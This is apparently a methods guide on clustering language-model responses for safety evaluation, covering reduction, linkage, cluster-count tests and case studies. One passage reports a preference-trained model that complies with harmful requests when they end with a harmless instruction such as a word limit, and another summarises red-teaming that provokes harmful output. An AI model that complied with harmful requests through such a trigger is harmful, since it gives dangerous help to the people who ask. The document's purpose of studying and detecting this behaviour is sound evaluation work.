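| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | UMAP from 768 to 20 dimensions | HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave points out |
| Kirk and colleagues | UMAP, one space for people and simulated users | HDBSCAN |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | UMAP to between 3 and 10 dimensions, 10 to 30 neighbours | K-means |
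| He and Lou | UMAP from 768 to 10 dimensions | Agglomerative |

Trustworthiness measures how far a reduction avoids creating false neighbours, meaning points that are among a response's k nearest after the reduction but weren't before:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ(r − k)

Here n is the number of responses. The sum is over every response's false neighbours, and r is the false neighbour's original rank, so a point that was the 110th nearest has r = 110. If there are no false neighbours, T is 1.

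Trustworthiness can be high even when many neighbours are false. If each of 1,000 responses has one false neighbour among its k = 10, originally ranked 110th, the sum is 1,000 × (110 − 10) = 100,000 and T is 0.99, even though a tenth of all the neighbours are false. Trustworthiness also doesn't count true neighbours that the reduction has moved away. It compares the layout only with the embeddings, so if the embeddings group responses by topic, a layout that preserves the topics but mixes refusals with other responses can still score well.

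### Checking the reduction

The most direct way to check whether reduction helps is to cluster the pool with and without it. Amate, Lounissi and colleagues (2026) did this on 20 labelled real-world datasets in *Assessing the impact of dimensionality reduction on clustering performance*. Reduction made little difference to k-means. Gaussian mixtures, which fit a bell-shaped cloud to each cluster, did best on average without reduction. Hierarchical clustering improved with some nonlinear reduction methods but not with ordinary PCA. None of the datasets was a collection of texts, and none had more than 166 dimensions, so long embeddings may behave differently. They also left out UMAP and t-SNE, partly because the results of these methods depend heavily on their settings.

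UMAP seems to help in some cases. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) clustered photographs of ten kinds of object, with and without first reducing the data to 20 dimensions. It matched 75.1% of the photographs to the right kind without reduction, 75.6% after PCA and 81.8% after UMAP. The paper concludes that UMAP doesn't invent structure, but better agreement with known labels can't show whether UMAP would invent groups in a pool of responses that has no clear ones.

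The gains for text were smaller in Cao and colleagues' study. They used a silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how distinct the vocabularies of four k-means clusters were. UMAP raised the score from about 0 to 0.04 for descriptions of job tasks and from 0.01 to 0.05 for qualifications, while PCA hardly changed it. The clusters still overlap heavily by this measure.

The evaluator should also vary the settings and the random seed, which affects where UMAP puts the points. He and Lou re-ran their analysis with 5 to 50 dimensions and five seeds for each. They compared the results with their original 15 themes using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. Changing only the seed gave an average of 0.73, and changing the number of dimensions gave averages from 0.70 to 0.75. The seed therefore had a considerable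 effect on the groupings, and the number of dimensions mattered no more than the seed. Four of the original themes appeared in only 26% to 71% of the other runs, and a single run would not have shown which four they were.

Searching for the settings that give the most readable clusters is riskier. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025) tuned UMAP and HDBSCAN together to find the most coherent topics. That is reasonable for exploring a pool, but the topics' coherence is then weak evidence that they are real, because the settings were chosen to maximise it.

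For PCA, the report should give the number of components and the share of variance kept. For UMAP, which has no equivalent share, it should give the number of dimensions, the neighbour count, the minimum distance and the seeds tried. The evaluator should also repeat the test on labelled pairs with the reduced embeddings, since the clustering algorithm will use those. If the reduction makes a long refusal indistinguishable from a long compliant answer, the evaluator needs to keep more dimensions or choose another method, however much variance the reduction kept.

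## How hierarchical clustering builds the classes

Once each response has a position and the evaluator has chosen a distance, an algorithm can form the classes. Hierarchical clustering produces a series of groupings, from one class per response to a single class for the whole pool, so the evaluator can decide afterwards how fine the classes should be. The usual version is agglomerative, which means that it works by merging:

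1. Put each of the n responses in its own cluster and compute the distance between every pair.
2. Merge the two closest clusters, and record the distance between them.
3. Compute the distance from the new cluster to each of the others.
4. Repeat from step 2 until one cluster is left, which takes n − 1 merges.

### Linkage

Step 3 needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster. Ward's method merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the sum of squares, which is the total squared distance from each response to the mean of its cluster.

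After each merge, the algorithm can work out the new distances from the old ones without going back to the responses. Lance and Williams published the general formula in 1967. If A and B have just merged and C is any other cluster, then

d(A∪B, C) = α_A d(A, C) + α_B d(B, C) + β d(A, B) + γ |d(A, C) − d(B, C)|

The table gives the coefficients, where n_A is the number of responses in A, N is n_A + n_B + n_C, and D is the straight-line distance between the means of A and B. *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (Schubert and Lang, 2023) lists these coefficients along with those for other linkages.

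| Linkage | Distance between A and B | α_A | α_B | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | min d(a, b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Complete | max d(a, b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | Σ d(a, b) / (n_A n_B) | n_A/(n_A + n_B) | n_B/(n_A + n_B) | 0 | 0 |
| Ward | n_A n_B D² / (n_A + n_B) | (n_A + n_C)/N | (n_B + n_C)/N | −n_C/N | 0 |

Some software reports twice the Ward value given here, or a square root of it. The order of the merges is the same.

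### Time and memory

The table of distances between n responses has n(n − 1)/2 entries. At 8 bytes per entry, it takes up 400 MB for 10,000 responses and would take up more than 300 GB for the 280,000 responses in *BioTIER*.

Following the four steps literally takes time proportional to n³, because every merge requires a search through all the remaining pairs. *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms* (Müllner, 2011) describes faster algorithms that take time proportional to n² for all four linkages, so clustering a pool twice as large takes four times as long instead of eight. Memory is usually the tighter limit. In Müllner's tests, a PC with 4 GB of memory ran out at 20,000 points for every linkage except single.

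For larger pools, *Introduction to Clustering Procedures*, in the manual for the statistics package SAS, suggests forming about 50 clusters with k-means and building the tree from those. Schubert and Lang summarise nearby points by their number, mean and spread, then cluster the summaries. With 50,000 artificial points in five dimensions, this cut the running time from 147 seconds to 5 when the points formed clumps, and from 143 to 13 when they were spread evenly. A response pool full of stock refusals should also compress well.

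### Five responses on a line

Suppose five responses lie at 0, 1, 3, 5.5 and 8.2 on a line from flat refusal to full compliance. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.7. The table shows every merge and its height, which is the distance between the two clusters being merged.

| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0} and {1} at 1 | {0} and {1} at 1 | {0} and {1} at 0.5 |
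| 2 | {0, 1} and {3} at 2 | {3} and {5.5} at 2.5 | {3} and {5.5} at 3.1 |
| 3 | {0, 1, 3} and {5.5} at 2.5 | {3, 5.5} and {8.2} at 5.2 | {3, 5.5} and {8.2} at 10.4 |
| 4 | {0, 1, 3, 5.5} and {8.2} at 2.7 | {0, 1} and {3, 5.5, 8.2} at 8.2 | {0, 1} and {3, 5.5, 8.2} at 30.8 |

The linkages differ at the second merge. Single linkage measures distance to the nearer member of {0, 1}, so the response at 3 is 2 away and joins that cluster. Complete linkage measures to the farther member, which is 3 away, so it merges 3 with 5.5, which is only 2.5 away. Ward's method also merges 3 with 5.5, because this increases the within-cluster sum of squares by (1/2) × 2.5² = 3.1, while adding 3 to {0, 1} would increase it by (2 × 1/3) × 2.5² = 4.2.

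To get two classes, the evaluator undoes the last merge. Single linkage then gives {0, 1, 3, 5.5} and {8.2}, while complete linkage and Ward's method give {0, 1} and {3, 5.5, 8.2}.

The single-linkage result is an example of chaining. Each merge joins two groups whose closest members are similar, but the final class contains both a flat refusal and a response more than halfway to compliance. Pools of real responses often contain hedged and partial answers that can link refusals to compliant answers in this way. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, single linkage puts most images of handwritten digits in one very large cluster. Most of the zeros get their own cluster, and the remaining clusters consist of stray points. But chaining helps when a class is long and thin, such as refusals whose length varies gradually.

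Complete linkage avoids chains but can separate close neighbours. The responses at 1 and 3 end up in different classes although they are only 2 apart, while those at 3 and 8.2 share a class although they are 5.2 apart.

Average linkage reaches a tie at the second merge. The mean distance from 3 to {0, 1} is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, the same as the distance from 3 to 5.5. If the software adds 3 to {0, 1}, the final two classes are {0, 1, 3} and {5.5, 8.2}. If it merges 3 with 5.5, the final classes are {0, 1, 3, 5.5} and {8.2}. Müllner counts both as valid outputs. Embeddings rarely tie exactly, but when distances are nearly tied, a small change in one response can still change the classes. In this example, moving the response at 3 to 2.9 gives the first result, and moving it to 3.1 gives the second.

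Changing the linkage has split the same five responses into three different pairs of classes. None of these splits is wrong, because responses spaced this evenly have no obvious dividing line.

### What Ward's method does to small classes

Because of the factor n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B), merging two large clusters increases the within-cluster sum of squares more than merging a small cluster into a large one at the same distance. Suppose 1,000 responses have been grouped into three clusters: 490 short refusals, 490 long refusals and 20 compliant answers. Merging the two kinds of refusal increases the sum by 490 × 490/980 = 245 times the squared distance between their means. Merging the compliant answers into the nearer group of refusals increases it by only 20 × 490/510 = 19.2 times the squared distance between those two means.

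Ward's method merges the short and long refusals first only if the compliant answers are at least about 3.6 times (√(245/19.2)) as far from the nearer group of refusals as the two groups are from each other. Otherwise, a cut into two classes separates short refusals from long ones and puts the compliant answers in the same class as one of those groups.

*Ward's Minimum-Variance Method*, a reference page, describes the method as strongly biased towards classes of about equal size and very sensitive to outliers. Because the criterion squares distances, one garbled response far from the others can shift the mean of its cluster or even form a class of its own.

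This bias does no harm when the real classes are compact and similar in size. In a SAS simulation with compact, poorly separated clusters, Ward's method and k-means recovered the clusters best, which SAS attributed to the same bias. But behavioural classes are often very unequal in size. An evaluator who uses Ward's method should therefore cut the tree into more classes than the final report needs, read some responses from each, and merge the classes that show the same behaviour.

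### Reading and cutting the dendrogram

A dendrogram shows the merges as a tree. Each response is a leaf at the bottom, and a horizontal bar joins two branches at the height where they merged. The height of the lowest bar connecting two responses is their distance in the tree. In the example, 0 and 5.5 meet at 2.5 under single linkage and at 8.2 under complete linkage. The left-to-right order of the leaves carries little information, because swapping the two branches under any bar leaves the tree unchanged.

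Cutting the tree at height h keeps the merges below h and undoes those above it. A cut at 4 through the complete-linkage tree gives three classes: {0, 1}, {3, 5.5} and {8.2}. With complete linkage, no two responses in a class can be more than h apart, whereas single linkage allows a class of any width as long as a chain of responses, each within h of the next, connects its members.

The evaluator can instead fix the number of classes and let the cut height vary. Suppose a second model's responses lie at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.82, the same pattern as the first model's at a tenth of the scale. Cutting at a height of 4 puts all of them in one class, which shows that the second model varies less. Fixing the number of classes at two splits both models' responses in two, even though the second model's classes may differ only in phrasing.

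Cutting the tree at a fixed height therefore suits comparisons of how varied two models' responses are, while cutting it into a fixed number of classes suits a team that has time to read, say, 20 classes. The second method produces the chosen number of classes whether or not the pool contains that many, so separate tests are needed to check that the classes are real.

Under Ward's method, a fixed cut height doesn't transfer between pools of different sizes. If every response in the example appeared twice, the height of the last merge would be 61.6 instead of 30.8, although the distances between the responses would be the same. The heights for single, complete and average linkage would not change.

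Centroid linkage, which uses the distance between cluster means without Ward's size factor, can make a later merge lower than an earlier one. If two points are 1 apart and a third is 1.03 from each, the first two merge at a height of 1, but the third is only 0.9 from their midpoint and so joins them at 0.9. Such inversions make a cut hard to interpret, and the four linkages in the table can't produce them.

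The cophenetic distance between two responses is the height at which they first share a cluster. The cophenetic correlation measures how well the tree preserves the original distances:

r = Σ(d − d̄)(c − c̄) / √[Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(c − c̄)²]

The sums run over all pairs of responses. For each pair, d is the original distance and c is the cophenetic distance. Their averages over all pairs are d̄ and c̄. A value of 1 means that the cophenetic distances increase exactly linearly with the original distances.

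For the five responses, r is 0.68 with single linkage and 0.59 with complete linkage. Average linkage gives 0.76 or 0.70, depending on how the software breaks the tie. Single linkage scores higher than complete linkage even though it chained four of the five responses together, so a higher correlation doesn't mean more useful classes. The measure also describes the whole tree, not the cut the evaluator uses. Like trustworthiness, it can be high even when the original distances mostly reflect topic.

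### Euclidean distance and normalised embeddings

Single, complete and average linkage work with any distance, including cosine distance. Ward's method assumes Euclidean (straight-line) distance, because the mean minimises the sum of the squares of these distances. Software will run Ward's update formula on any table of distances, but if the distances aren't Euclidean, the result is no longer the increase in the sum of squares.

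Normalising the embeddings (dividing each one by its length) lets an evaluator use Ward's method and still compare responses by direction. The squared straight-line distance between two normalised embeddings is twice their cosine distance, so merging two single responses increases the within-cluster sum of squares by exactly their cosine distance. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their mean is (0.7, 0.7). Each point's squared distance from the mean is 0.02, so the merge adds 0.04, which equals the cosine distance, 1 − 0.96. For larger clusters, the sum of squares is the number of responses times one minus their average cosine similarity, counting each response's similarity to itself.

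Normalising removes any information in the length of the embedding. It also has to come after dimensionality reduction, because PCA and UMAP don't keep lengths at 1. An evaluator who normalises first and reduces afterwards is clustering by straight-line distance in the reduced space.

Clustering programs also differ in the input they need. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that two functions in R, a statistics language, gave different trees from the same distances. One carried out Ward's method only if the user squared the distances first, while the other squared them itself.

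Cosine distances between normalised embeddings are already proportional to squared Euclidean distances, so they suit clustering functions that expect squared distances as input. A function that squares its input would square them again and minimise a different quantity. The safest option is to give the software the normalised embeddings and let it compute the distances.

### K-means and HDBSCAN

K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centroids, often chosen partly at random, and assigns each response to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its responses and repeats both steps until no response changes cluster. Different starting points can give different results, so people usually run it several times and keep the run with the smallest sum of squares.

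Ward's method, like k-means, is designed to keep the sum of squares within classes low, but it can't undo a merge. In the five-response example, its two classes have means of 0.5 and 5.57 and a combined sum of squares of 14.0. The response at 3 is slightly closer to 0.5, so one step of k-means would move it and give {0, 1, 3} and {5.5, 8.2}. That reduces the sum of squares to 8.3, the lowest possible for two classes. Schubert and Lang say that a Ward tree cut at k clusters is usually worse than k-means by this measure, often substantially.

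K-means produces no tree, and a run with five clusters may not simply split one of the clusters from a run with four. *HERCULES* (Petnehazi and Aradi, 2025) builds a hierarchy with k-means by clustering the centroids again at each level, and uses a language model to name the resulting clusters. K-means doesn't require a table of distances between every pair of responses. With 280,000 responses and 50 clusters, each pass computes 14 million distances, compared with 39 billion for the full table.

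HDBSCAN looks for regions where responses are dense:

1. For each response, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, known as its core distance. The evaluator chooses m.
2. Redefine the distance between two responses as the largest of three numbers: the original distance and their two core distances.
3. Build a single-linkage tree from the new distances.
4. Go down the tree from the top. If a branch that splits off has fewer responses than a minimum size, treat them as dropping out instead of forming a cluster.
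5. Keep the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. Responses outside them are noise points.

Step 2 reduces chaining by increasing the distance between isolated responses and the others. With m = 2 in the example, the second-nearest neighbour of the response at 8.2 is 5.2 away, so that response joins the others at a distance of 5.2 instead of 2.7. The distance between the responses at 3 and 5.5 grows only from 2.5 to 2.7.

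Hierarchical clustering is a good choice for pools of up to perhaps 20,000 responses when the evaluator wants to see broad classes and their subdivisions. K-means suits much larger pools, particularly if the aim is just to divide the responses into manageable parts. Like Ward's method, it tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it can also merge a rare behaviour into a large cluster.

HDBSCAN works best when a model repeats a few stock responses and the evaluator also wants a list of the responses that don't match any of them. However, a behaviour with fewer examples than the minimum cluster size can't form a cluster, and the responses left unclustered as noise can make up most of the pool, as they did with the reasoning sentences in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. If 30% of the pool is noise, the class shares add up to only 0.7, and an estimate for the whole pool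 needs a separate sample from the noise.

### STAR's 20 clusters of red-teaming dialogues

Red teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful output. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave 225 people randomly generated instructions on which rule to make a model break and, for some rules, which demographic group to target. The researchers then compared the topics of the resulting dialogues with those in two earlier red-teaming datasets, one from Anthropic and one from the hacker conference DEF CON, and in real conversations that users had flagged.

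The researchers took up to 4,000 dialogues from each source, 14,791 in all, and used UMAP to reduce the embeddings to two dimensions. They applied Ward's method to these points and cut the tree at 20 clusters so that people could inspect them all. They fixed these settings in advance to avoid picking a flattering result. Two reviewers labelled each cluster independently and disagreed on two, which they settled with a third reviewer.

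The clusters ranged from 170 to 1,263 dialogues. The largest covered gender and race bias, and 1,013 of its dialogues came from STAR. So did 645 of the 854 dialogues in a cluster on racism. STAR's instructions included both subjects. In the cluster of requests for help with malicious acts, 797 of the 884 dialogues came from Anthropic.

Most of the labels describe what people asked about rather than what the model did. Two clusters have labels about refusing or being unable to respond, but a refusal to write something racist could also be in the racism cluster, so the cluster sizes don't measure the refusal rate. Some labels also combine unrelated subjects, such as account passwords and stories, which suggests that 20 was chosen for convenience and not because the responses fall naturally into 20 groups.

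The counts are better evidence than the map. Weidinger and colleagues write in one place that STAR's dialogues are less clustered on the map than those of the other red-teaming efforts, and in another that the clustering is similar. They also caution that differences in style between the models may have affected the embeddings. They don't report repeating the analysis with other UMAP seeds, and changing the seed considerably changed He and Lou's themes.

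### Finding unexpected behaviour after training

Clustering can also group changes in behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did this for OLMo 2, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data. They compared the model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response in a pair over the other.

For each test prompt, they took the responses of both versions and had the earlier version read them. They averaged its activations (the numbers it computes internally) over each response, then subtracted the average for the old response from the average for the new one. The result is a vector that represents the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the average for the rejected response from that for the accepted one in the same way. They then filled a matrix with the cosine similarities:

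S_ij = cos(change on test prompt i, direction of training pair j)

Each row shows which training pairs resemble the change on one prompt. Ward's method grouped the rows, and then the columns, by Euclidean distance. Two prompts with the rows (0.6, 0.1, −0.4) and (0.5, 0.2, −0.5) are only 0.17 apart, so they can be neighbours even if their texts have nothing in common.

A sample of 350 prompts and 350 training pairs contained four clusters of interest. In one, the later version had learned to put headings in bold. In another, it gave longer replies to short greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The earlier version refused these requests and the later one complied, and the matching training pairs favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. The fourth consisted of training pairs that correctly favoured refusal, which had negative similarities with the same harmful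 requests.

The third cluster led the researchers to a behaviour they had not specified in advance. After preference training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, with 100 responses each, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time, while the earlier version almost never did.

Separate tests confirmed the two harmless changes. The later version's replies to a greeting averaged 34 tokens, up from 20, and it used about six times as many bold markers. To test the cause of the harmful behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to the average change on 150 new prompts. Retraining without the top 30,000 cut the harmful rate to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 at random left it at 6.7%. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses within the top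 30,000 pairs cut it to 1.7%, but swapping them within random pairs also reduced it, to 5.0%.

These tests are good evidence that the behaviour is real and that the training data contributed to it. They are weaker evidence for the clustering, because people picked the four clusters by eye from a reordered matrix. The researchers found the same four in further random samples, but by then they knew what to look for. OLMo 3, a new model, was a harder test. The method found a cluster of harmful role-play requests, and when the researchers reran those prompts, the rate of harmful responses was 39% before preference training and 70% after it. Few other developers release the training data and intermediate model versions that the method needs.

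## How many classes there are, and whether they are real

K-means and a dendrogram cut into a fixed number of classes both return as many clusters as the evaluator asks for, even if the pool has none. Suppose 1,000 responses are spaced evenly along a line from curt to wordy. K-means with two clusters cuts the line in half and removes 75% of the variance. With three clusters, it cuts the line into thirds and removes 89%. Someone who read a typical response from each part would notice clear differences and could easily name the parts.

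An evaluator who publishes a list of classes usually implies that the responses fall into distinct groups and that the list has the right number of them. Each claim needs its own test.

### Silhouette score

For each response, let a be its average distance to the others in its cluster, and b its average distance to the responses in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

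A value near 1 means the response is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means it lies on a boundary, and a negative value means another cluster is closer. The evaluator averages s over the pool for several numbers of clusters and keeps the number with the highest average.

The five responses at 0, 1, 3, 5.5 and 8.2 have no obvious dividing line, yet splitting them into {0, 1, 3} and {5.5, 8.2} gives an average silhouette score of 0.55. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure, so this split would pass. The average is 0.44 for {0, 1} and {3, 5.5, 8.2}, and 0.29 for {0, 1, 3, 5.5} and {8.2}.

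The evenly spread line scores even higher, at 0.63 with two clusters, 0.59 with three and 0.57 with four. The silhouette requires at least two clusters, so it can't show that a pool has only one. A high score is weak evidence of real classes unless the evaluator has checked that structureless data of a similar shape scores lower.

The silhouette score can also favour merging a rare class into a common one. Take the earlier pool of 490 short refusals, 490 long refusals and 20 compliant answers. Suppose responses of the same kind are 1 apart on average, compliant answers are 3 from long refusals, and short refusals are 10 from long refusals and 13 from compliant answers. The three correct clusters score 0.78. Merging the compliant answers with the long refusals raises the score to 0.89, because the nearest cluster to the 490 long refusals is then 10 away instead of 3.

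### Gap statistic

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie introduced in 2001, compares the pool with data that has no clusters:

1. Cluster the pool with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and record log W_k, where W_k is the sum of squares within the clusters.
2. Generate, say, 50 reference datasets of the same size, with points spread uniformly over the same range.
3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way and average its values of log W_k.
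4. Compute Gap(k) = average reference log W_k − log W_k for the pool.
5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s, where s allows for random variation between the reference datasets.

Going from one cluster to two lowers log W by 1.39 both on the evenly spread line and in the reference data, so the gap doesn't grow and the test correctly gives one cluster. If the responses instead form two tight groups, centred at 0.1 and 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, log W falls by 4.17 and the gap grows by 2.79.

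The result depends on the reference data. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the responses lie evenly along the diagonal of a square. Splitting them in half lowers log W by 1.39, but splitting reference points spread evenly over the square lowers it by only 0.47, because each half is still as tall as the square. The gap grows by 0.92, so the test result is at least two clusters when there are none. Spreading the reference points over a box aligned with the pool's principal components fixes this example, but real embeddings can have curved shapes that no box fits well.

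The evaluator should also generate the reference points in the original space and put them through every step that the pool goes through, including UMAP. UMAP can create clumps of its own, so comparing its output with uniform points in five dimensions doesn't show whether the clumps were in the responses.

### Bayesian information criterion

A mixture model describes the pool as a blend of clusters that each have a specified shape, such as a bell-shaped cloud. Adding a cluster can always improve the fit, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for it:

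BIC = p log n − 2 log L

Here p is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of responses, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the pool. The evaluator chooses the number of clusters, including one, that gives the lowest BIC.

The von Mises–Fisher distribution, a round concentration of points on the surface of a sphere, is a suitable cluster shape for embeddings of length 1. In 128 dimensions, each further cluster usually adds 129 quantities to estimate: 127 for its direction, one for its tightness and one for its share. With 750 responses, that adds 129 × log 750, or about 854, to the BIC. To offset this, a new cluster has to raise log L by at least 427.

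If a behavioural class doesn't have the assumed shape, the model may need several clusters to describe it. For example, refusals that range gradually from curt to long form a curved band, which several round clusters fit better than one. The number of clusters also tends to rise with the number of responses. Going from 750 to 2,150 responses nearly triples the improvement in fit from splitting such a band, but raises the penalty per cluster by only 16%. The BIC therefore estimates how many clusters of the assumed shape the data can support, which can be far more than the number of behaviours.

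### Stability under resampling

If the clusters reflect something lasting in the models' behaviour, a slightly different sample of responses should produce them again:

1. Draw two random samples, each with 80% of the pool.
2. Cluster both with the same settings.
3. Compare the two groupings on the responses that are in both samples, about 64% of the pool.
4. Repeat perhaps 50 times for each number of clusters.

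The adjusted Rand index, which He and Lou used to compare their UMAP runs, works with pairs of responses. Let A be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, P the number together in the first, Q the number together in the second and N the number of all pairs. Then

ARI = (A − E) / (M − E), with E = PQ/N and M = (P + Q)/2

E is the value of A expected by chance. One grouping of the five responses is {0, 1, 3} and {5.5, 8.2}, and another is {0, 1} and {3, 5.5, 8.2}. Each grouping puts 4 of the 10 pairs together, and 2 of these pairs are the same in both, so E is 1.6 and the index is (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) = 0.17. Moving one of the five responses brings the agreement close to chance, but in a large pool it would hardly change the index.

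A low index is a good reason not to report the clusters, at least with that number of clusters. If a pool has two real classes and the evaluator asks for three, the algorithm may split a different class each time it runs.

A high index proves less. If two separate samples of 1,000 responses are drawn from the evenly spread line, their cuts will usually fall within about 1% of the line's length of each other, which gives an index of about 0.96. The cut is stable because the line has a middle, even though nothing changes there. Running the same test on structureless reference data shows how much stability the shape of the pool produces by itself.

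The index also gives rare classes very little weight. If one run separates the 490 short refusals, 490 long refusals and 20 compliant answers, and another merges the compliant answers into the long refusals, the index is still 0.96. The evaluator should therefore also measure the stability of each cluster, by finding its best match in the other run and dividing the number of responses in both clusters by the number in either. This overlap is 490/510 (0.96) for the long refusals but 20/510 (0.04) for the compliant answers.

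### Agreement with human labels

Even a stable cluster may reflect only length or topic, so people still have to sort some responses by hand. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Their dataset, POTATO, has 131 questions, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, that each have more than one correct short answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

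The researchers then grouped the same answers automatically. Two methods used two-way entailment, judged by either GPT-4o-mini or a small natural language inference model. The others clustered embeddings by cosine distance, using either HDBSCAN or DBSCAN, an older method that links answers within a fixed radius. The table shows average agreement with the person's grouping on the questions whose answers fell into more than one class.

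| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairs treated alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Entailment, small model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

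The Fowlkes–Mallows index is A/√(PQ), where A, P and Q are the same counts as in the adjusted Rand index. Normalised mutual information measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much knowing a response's class in one grouping helps to predict its class in the other. The last column is the share of pairs that the person and the method both put together or both kept apart.

A different method scores best on each measure, and the leading scores are close. McCabe and colleagues conclude that entailment matches the person best on most measures, but DBSCAN did about as well with the right radius. The smallest radius tested, 0.05, gave the best mutual information among the embedding methods and was also the best distance limit for SINdex. At a radius of 0.15, mutual information fell to 0.27, while the Fowlkes–Mallows index fell only to 0.79.

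The Fowlkes–Mallows index stays high because it penalises merging classes only lightly. Suppose the person puts 80 answers in one class and 20 in another, and a method puts all 100 in a single cluster. The method has not separated the two classes, yet the index is 0.82 and the two groupings agree on 68% of pairs. Mutual information and the adjusted Rand index are both 0. When one class dominates, an evaluator should report at least one of these stricter measures.

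POTATO's answers are much shorter than most responses in a safety evaluation, so the scores probably won't carry over to long refusals with warnings and partial instructions. With a single annotator, it's also impossible to say how much better a method could have done. If two people agree at 0.8, a method that agrees with one of them at 0.75 is doing well. For their own pools, evaluators should have two people independently sort a few hundred responses and compare the clusters with each person's groups.

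### More than one valid grouping

A pool can have several real groupings at different levels of detail. Suppose half of 1,000 responses refuse and half comply, and half of each kind include a warning. One evaluator reports two classes of 500 and another reports four classes of 250. The two reports are compatible because each small class lies entirely within a large one, yet the adjusted Rand index between the groupings is only 0.50. A third evaluator could group the same responses by whether they include a warning, and that grouping would be just as real.

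The number of classes often depends on the clustering settings. Schaeffer and colleagues ran HDBSCAN on 750 metaphors for each of 12 topics. The median number of clusters per topic was 32.5 when a cluster needed at least 5 responses, 11.5 when it needed at least 15, and 4 when it needed at least 50.

The tests above can rule out some groupings, but when a coarse and a fine grouping both pass, the choice between them depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who reports a number of classes should therefore also state how alike two responses must be to share a class, and what percentage of the responses fall in each class. A model with about 8% of its responses in each of twelve classes behaves very differently from one with 89% in one class and 1% in each of the other eleven.

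### Do metaphors for time form two clusters?

A recent dispute shows how much can depend on these choices. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models converge on similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this could make human thought more uniform. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times and used PCA to plot the 1,250 responses in two dimensions. The plot shows a large group of responses that compare time to a river and a smaller group that compare it to a weaver. They took this as a sign that models from different companies converge on the same ideas.

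Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They chose 12 topics in advance, including time, love and food, and collected 50 metaphors per model for each. They also analysed 2,150 of the original team's responses about time, from 43 open-weight models. These models came from the wider study of more than 70, and were not the 25 in the famous plot.

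The first objection is that a two-dimensional picture leaves out most of the data. Two principal components kept 25% to 41% of the variance in the new responses, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and 18% to 19% in the original ones. Keeping 90% of the variance required 60 to 110 components for the new responses and more than 150 for the original ones.

This shows that the picture is incomplete, but not that there are more than two clusters. Suppose embeddings have 50 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within a class, and the means of two equally large classes are 6 apart along one dimension. Two principal components then keep only 19% of the variance, but a cut halfway between the classes sorts 99.9% of responses correctly. The researchers say the spread of variance rules out only a tight two-cluster structure.

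They then counted clusters without first reducing the responses to two dimensions, using the mixture model and HDBSCAN, both described earlier, and a spectral method. The spectral method links each response to its 20 nearest neighbours, then uses the resulting network's eigenvalues to estimate how many loosely connected parts it has. The "matched samples" in the table are three draws of 750 original responses, each from 15 models, to match the size of the new pool.

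| Method | New responses, all 12 topics | New responses, time | Original responses, time | Original responses, matched samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with lowest BIC | 22 to 41 | 31 | 42 | 16 to 18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6 to 17 | 11 | 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Spectral method | 4 to 23 | 14 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

Every method found clearly more than two clusters in the new responses. The results for the original responses are much less clear. HDBSCAN and the spectral method found four or five clusters in the full set and one to three in the matched samples. Some coarser settings gave exactly two in the full set. Schaeffer and colleagues had also chosen the HDBSCAN setting that finds the most clusters for a given minimum size, within the range they considered.

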